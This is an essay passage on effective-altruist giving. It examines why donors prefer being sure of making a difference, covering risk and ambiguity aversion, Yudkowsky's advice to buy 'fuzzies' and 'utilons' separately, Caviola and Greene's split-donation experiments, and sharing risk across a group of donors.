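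Risk avoidance is less help in explaining Evie. Buchak compares three programmes with the same expected value: one does a little good almost for certain, one lowers the chance of a catastrophe and one raises the chance of a wonderful outcome. People who avoid risk prefer to insure against the catastrophe, and people who like risk prefer the lottery ticket, so neither group prefers the steady programme. (A health gift that also helps if the catastrophe happens can be an exception, as in the earlier toy example.)

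A dislike of unclear probabilities can favour the steady programme. Suppose a gift lowers the chance of losing 100 units by about one percentage point, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. A donor who gives three-quarters of the weight to the most pessimistic figure and the rest to the most optimistic one values the gift at 0.75 units, compared with 1 for the steady programme. Greaves and colleagues reply that humanity's chance of extinction is already very unclear, and that there is no particular reason to think the gift makes it less clear. The unclear figure in the example is the donor's own contribution, so she is again focusing on her own part.

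This attitude doesn't lead people to choose stochastically dominated options, but it can still make a group save fewer lives than it could. Suppose two people bet on opposite colours from the same urn, and each winning bet saves lives. Exactly one of them will win, whatever the mixture of balls. Yet each may avoid an urn with an unknown mixture, even if a win there would save slightly more lives.

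Other people refuse to stake everything on tiny probabilities. A commenter on Clatterbuck's essay pointed out that someone might find such bets so fanatical that she stops using stochastic dominance as a guide but still rejects any option that turns out worse whether the coin lands heads or tails. But Greaves and colleagues note that ignoring tiny probabilities supports Evie's choice only if she applies the rule to her chance of making a difference, since extinction itself may be quite likely.

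A simpler explanation is that donors distrust the estimates. A commenter on the post about Alex thought that people who cite risk usually mean that we are bad at abstract reasoning and should rely on evidence. If so, they wouldn't accept the figure of 2,500 lives.

Counting gains and losses from a starting point, a habit for which Clatterbuck cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, needn't be self-regarding either. Someone with this habit would judge Jane's gift the same way she judges her own, so the habit could explain the protest against Jane even if the protest doesn't rest on a moral principle.

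In *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason to donate to multiple charities?*, Snowden (2015) answers no for a single decision, but suggests that short-term caution may be reasonable if it keeps a donor from losing the motivation to give. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. If she is right, the case for caution depends on what we owe to the recipients, and donors should look at how recipients fare rather than at their own records.

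### Repairing the preference

*Better difference-making views*, a sympathetic essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to repair the preference. One problem is that almost any action might backfire. Suppose acting and doing nothing each have a 50% chance of leading to a tornado, but in opposite circumstances. A donor who acts is equally likely to cause a tornado or prevent one. The two options are equally good for the world, but a risk-averse donor will do nothing, because the harm she might cause counts for more with her than the harm she might prevent. If most gifts carry risks like this, she may never give.

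One repair is to use an S-shaped curve, such as the arctangent function, which flattens for large losses as well as large gains. Causing a tornado and preventing one then cancel out. But this doesn't help with dominance. In "Swap and sweeten", A scores 1.47 on the arctangent curve, while B scores less than 0.79 however large x is.

Another repair is to sort each option's results from worst to best before comparing them. In "Swap and sweeten", doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. The differences from doing nothing are then 10 and 10 for A, and 10 and 10 + x for B, so the donor chooses B. This always rules out dominated options, but the donor no longer compares what happens if she acts with what would have happened otherwise in the same circumstances. B gets credit for 10 units on heads, where it would make no difference. Her choice can also depend on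 the welfare of people her gift doesn't affect.

A donor could also stop treating inaction as the starting point and compare every option with every other. Her preference between two charities may then depend on whether a third is available. The method can also favour long shots. Suppose she can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Compared with the gamble, the sure thing has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 999,999 fewer lives, and a risk-averse curve magnifies that loss. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference may therefore have to take the gamble if she compares the options in both directions.

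## Should altruists buy the feeling separately?

A donor who wants to be sure of helping could satisfy that wish cheaply and spend the rest of her money on whatever does the most good. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this advice in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, a post on the forum LessWrong dated 1 April 2009. "Fuzzies" are the warm feelings that come from helping, and "utilons" are units of good done.

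Yudkowsky starts with a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen when she could work an extra hour and donate the money to hire someone. He doesn't object if the hour keeps her motivated, but he thinks she should also donate her pay from some of her hours at the office.

In his other example, he was out on a walk when he saw a parked car with its boot wide open, so he rang the bell and told the owners. He already worked for a non-profit, and he doubted that this was the most good he could do with a minute of his time. But he argued that small kindnesses restore his willpower, and that his altruism might fade if he walked past problems. He called the act a "selfish good deed" because he is the one who benefits directly. Other people benefit later, if it keeps him working on their behalf. To his surprise, calling it selfish didn't spoil the feeling, so long as someone thanked him.

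An act meant only to produce a feeling doesn't also have to be the best use of the money. Yudkowsky therefore advises a new billionaire to buy fuzzies, status and utilons separately, because a single $10 million gift to a breast cancer charity would provide all three badly. For fuzzies, the billionaire should find a hard-working student who is about to drop out of college for lack of money and give her a cheque for $10,000. For status, he should give $100,000 to something fashionable, such as an X-Prize, and brag about it for years. He should then give everything else to the charity with the most expected utilons per dollar, until another charity would do more with the next dollar, ignoring fuzzies, status and any dislike of unclear probabilities.

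Yudkowsky suggests spending at least 20 times as much on utilons as on fuzzies. A donor with a yearly budget of $2,100 could spend up to $100 on fuzzies and would use expected value to decide where to give the rest. Money spent on status doesn't count towards either sum, because he regards status as unrelated to altruism. The fuzzy purchase also has to help someone, or at least do no harm.

### How small a purchase is enough?

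Alex chose to save 250 lives over an average of 2,500. Under the 20-to-1 rule, about $47,600 of Alex's $1 million would go to the poverty charity and save about 12 people. The rest would go to work on existential risk and save about 2,381 on average. Alex would give up only 4% of the expected good and could still be nearly sure of having saved someone.

That is a very good trade if all Alex wants is to have saved somebody, but a bad one if Alex values the square root of the number of lives saved. Suppose the full $1 million buys a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 2.5 million people, and a smaller gift buys a proportionally smaller chance. Alex would still give everything to the poverty charity, which scores 15.8, compared with about 5 for the 20-to-1 split and 1.6 for giving everything to work on existential risk.

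Some people do seem to be satisfied by giving a small share to direct help. Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, argued that giving 95% to risky projects and 5% to direct help is nearly as good as giving 100% to the risky ones, and much easier to live with. Someone replied that utilitarians don't care much about fuzzies and that nobody else would find the argument relevant. Tomasik answered that he might take the advice himself. He found it hard to live with a greater than 99.9% chance that all his efforts would make no difference, and he wanted to know that he had reduced some suffering, "even a small amount".

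Most donors seem to want more than 5%. *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (Caviola and Greene, 2023) reports an experiment in which 895 Americans decided what to do with up to $100, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. Some could give only to their favourite charity or to a deworming charity that experts consider about 100 times as effective as a typical one, and 82% of them chose their favourite. Others could also choose an even split, and 52% of them did. The effective charity received an average of $14.51 from the group offered the split, 76% more than the $8.23 it received from the other group.

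Further experiments suggested that the split was popular because people who chose it felt that giving half to their favourite charity was almost as personally meaningful as giving it the whole amount. In another experiment, Caviola and Greene varied how much of a split gift went to the favourite. Raising that share from 10% to 40% increased the proportion of people who accepted the split from 31% to 46%. Raising it from 60% to 90% added only five percentage points. So the satisfaction did level off, for most people at around half the gift. When people could choose any division, the median share given to the favourite charity was 75%.

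Splitting also attracted people who would otherwise have done more good. The share who gave everything to the effective charity was 18% without the option of an even split and only 3% with it. A donor who already allocates all their giving by expected value could therefore do less good by splitting.

Caviola and Greene then built a donation website, Giving Multiplier, which adds more matching money, provided by some of its donors, the more a donor gives to the effective charity. By June 2026, the site had recorded 15,322 donations worth $6.07 million, of which $3.87 million (64%) went to effective charities. These donors are more generous to the effective charity than the people in the experiment, but they are an unusual group. *Giving Multiplier after 14 months* reports that science-minded podcast audiences responded far better than users of Reddit or Twitter. The site has no control group,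 so the totals can't show how much of the money would have gone to effective charities anyway. But most early donors surveyed said they hadn't previously heard of the effective charity they supported.

None of this is direct evidence about the wish for assurance, because neither the favourite charity nor the effective one has to be safe. Offering an even split raised donations about as much when the effective charity worked on global catastrophic risks as when it worked on poverty. People wanted to keep a personal attachment, and they may have given little thought to the odds.

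### When the worry is about the main gift

A side purchase is less help to someone who wants to know that her career, or her largest gift, mattered. One commenter on the post about Alex had given up a planned career in the genomics of neglected tropical diseases to work on existential risk. Six years later, a "nagging voice" still worried about this, and the researcher tried to quiet it by giving to disease charities such as the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. (Some effective altruists avoid that same charity because they think bednets are a surer thing.)

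The donations gave the researcher some assurance of having helped someone. But the researcher worried more about having chosen the wrong work than about making a sensible bet that failed, and donating to a deworming programme does not address the first worry. The researcher also doubted that anyone could ever point to a catastrophe the work had clearly prevented.

For someone in this position, it might help more to make the main work itself feel worthwhile. *Binding Fuzzies and Utilons Together*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Yudkowsky's advice for individuals but argues that the movement should bring the two aims closer together. It contrasts the Against Malaria Foundation's website, which is full of statistics, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation's, which opens with the story of one sick child. People tend to give more to an identified person than to a statistical group,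 so the post suggests that effective charities tell such stories too, without hiding the numbers.

The post also cites research by Adam Grant and colleagues in which workers were more productive when they felt more emotionally engaged, for example after contact with people their work helped. The effects were large, but the post urges caution because its two writers knew of no replications. If the findings are right, they favour pursuing the two aims together rather than separately, since the workers met people who had benefited from the workers' own jobs. A stranger's thanks for a small kindness might not have the same effect.

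This approach is hardest to use where the wish for assurance is strongest. Work on extinction risk mostly benefits people who don't exist yet and so can't give testimonials. A psychologist who commented on the post said that vivid portrayals of nuclear war or mass suffering can overwhelm people, and that he had stopped assigning one essay on wild animals because it could cause depression and panic attacks in his students. Another concern raised in the post is that emotional appeals could attract members who care less about effectiveness, or tempt charities to overspend on marketing. Stories also can't make a project more likely to succeed, so a moving one might make Evie feel more warmly about preventing extinction without changing her odds.

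### Do small good deeds keep people giving?

Yudkowsky's defence of selfish good deeds depends on the claim that they keep him altruistic, but he says he never tested this because it didn't seem worth the risk. He also warns that what restores one person's willpower may not work for another.

Research gives little support to his premise that willpower is a supply that runs down and needs refilling. In 2016, more than 20 laboratories tried to reproduce a standard experiment in which using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next, and found almost no effect. A good deed might still keep someone altruistic by reminding her why she cares.

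Psychologists have also studied the opposite danger, moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to do less good afterwards. Someone who rings a stranger's doorbell, for example, might use that as an excuse to skip the main donation. Early experiments pointed to a modest effect, but later reanalysis suggested that journals' preference for positive results had exaggerated it. Most of these experiments measure what people do minutes later, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about whether they are still giving years later. Caviola and Greene likewise measured only immediate donations and left the long-term effects of splitting to future research.

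Even if small deeds don't sustain altruism, they may cost the main cause less than the 20-to-1 rule implies. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, written shortly before the post on fuzzies, Yudkowsky points out that people divide their money into "mental accounts", and money from some accounts takes more willpower to part with. People also spread their gifts to limit their regret if one cause fails. Hearing about another cause may therefore increase the total they are willing to give. If the $100 for fuzzies would otherwise have gone on restaurant meals, it doesn't reduce the $2,000.

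He concluded that, in appeals for support, telling people that a project is the best thing they can do motivates them little more than telling them it is a good thing to do. It also invites comparisons that may spoil their satisfaction with what they have already given. This conflicts somewhat with his advice to the billionaire, since a donor who learns that her favourite gift only bought fuzzies may enjoy it less.

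In Caviola and Greene's experiment, people offered a second charity gave no more overall than people who could give only to their favourite, so the results don't support the hope that an extra cause increases total giving. However, each participant was dividing a possible $100 windfall, so all their donations came from one sum. The result might be different for people giving from their own income.

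The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has offered another argument for caution, based on how long donors keep giving. Someone who gives away 90% of her income will probably give up within a few years, while someone who gives 10% may continue for life. If the first donor lasts four years, she gives 3.6 years' income. If the second lasts 40, she gives 4 years' income, so the modest plan does more good. The 10% option resembles a real lifetime pledge, the main programme in Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* (2025).

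The same reasoning applies to risk. If a person knows she will stop trying to do good after five years without visible success, she may do more good by choosing safer projects, even if she cares only about expected value. But this justifies only a limited amount of caution. Suppose she would stick with a safe project for 40 years and it does one unit of good a year. A risky project that she would abandon after five years is still better if it averages more than eight units a year. Alex thinks work on existential risk is ten times as good as the alternative, so this argument wouldn't justify Alex's choice. And if a small side purchase would keep the person from quitting, she should make it and stay with the risky project.

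### Paying for caution openly

A donor could also admit that she wants to be sure of making a difference and treat this as a personal goal, like wanting a holiday. People are allowed to have aims besides doing the most good, so she doesn't have to pretend that the wish is altruistic. But she does have to ask how much good she would give up for it. A holiday might cost a few thousand dollars that she could have donated, but if Alex gives everything to the poverty charity, 2,250 fewer lives are saved on average. That is a lot to give up for a personal preference, especially when Alex could try the 20-to-1 rule first.

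Rethink Priorities' models of different charities make this loss easier to see because they compare results at several levels of aversion to making no difference. To find her own level, a donor can ask herself what smallest chance of saving 1,000 people she would accept instead of saving 10 for certain. That chance was 3% in the earlier example of mild aversion, and it is 10% for someone who squares the chance of success, as in Buchak's example.

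The models represent caution in different ways. One gives extra weight to an option's worse results based on how they rank among its possible results. Another bases the extra weight on how bad the results are, so a small chance of doing great harm matters more. A third is for donors who count a reduction in risk as a difference made, and it gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of that reduction.

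A cautious donor doesn't always have to choose between a safe project that does little and a risky one that may do a lot. In Rethink Priorities' results, campaigns to free hens from cages avert more than ten times as much suffering as the Against Malaria Foundation at almost every level of caution. The campaigns do badly only at the highest setting of the model that magnifies large harms. Among projects to reduce extinction risk, those with smaller but more reliable effects remain worthwhile to a slightly cautious donor, while the riskier ones look worse than doing nothing. The comparison with the foundation depends on how much hens can suffer, so a donor who doubts those estimates may not feel any surer of having done good.

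### Sharing the risk

People who want assurance can also get it as a group. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, drawing partly on an early version of Greaves and colleagues' work, imagines four equally likely states of the world. A safe option saves one life in every state, while each of four risky options saves five lives in a different state and none in the others. A donor who values the square root of the lives she saves gives the safe option a score of 1 and each risky option about 0.56, so she chooses the safe option.

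Suppose four such donors act together and each takes a different risky option. Exactly one of the options will succeed, so the group is certain to save five people, while four safe choices would save four. Like Rio and Renzo, they do better by counting what they achieve as a group.

The guarantee holds only if the four gambles depend on different states. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of success, there would be a 32% chance that all four failed. In a larger group with 20 independent gambles, the chance that all fail drops to about 0.3%, and the group saves 25 people on average instead of 20. An organisation that advises many donors could therefore be almost sure of doing some good by recommending risky projects, although each cautious donor, thinking only of her own gift, would reject the advice.

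Pooling helps Evie much less. If every $1,000 has a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction, a billion people giving as much as she does would together have only a one in a million billion chance. Even that group couldn't expect to make a difference, so she would have to care about something other than assurance, or doubt that the odds are so poor.

If this arrangement works for the four donors, it is also unclear why they should stop at four. Each has agreed to regard a friend's success as partly her own, and she might say that this agreement entitles her to share the credit. But strangers who happen to fund different projects spread the risk just as well without any agreement. If she counts their successes too, she eventually counts everyone's, and then she cares about how well the world goes. On that scale, her own gift is usually too small for caution to make sense.

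A donor who faces the same choice every day would want to commit to the gamble each time, because over a lifetime some of the gambles will almost certainly succeed. On her last day, she will want to switch to the safe option if she counts only the people she saves that day. But if she counts everyone she saves in her life, she should take the gamble once she has saved three people, because it then gives the higher expected square root of her lifetime total. To defend the safe choice, she would need a reason to count a single day separately, just as the four friends would need a reason to stop at four.
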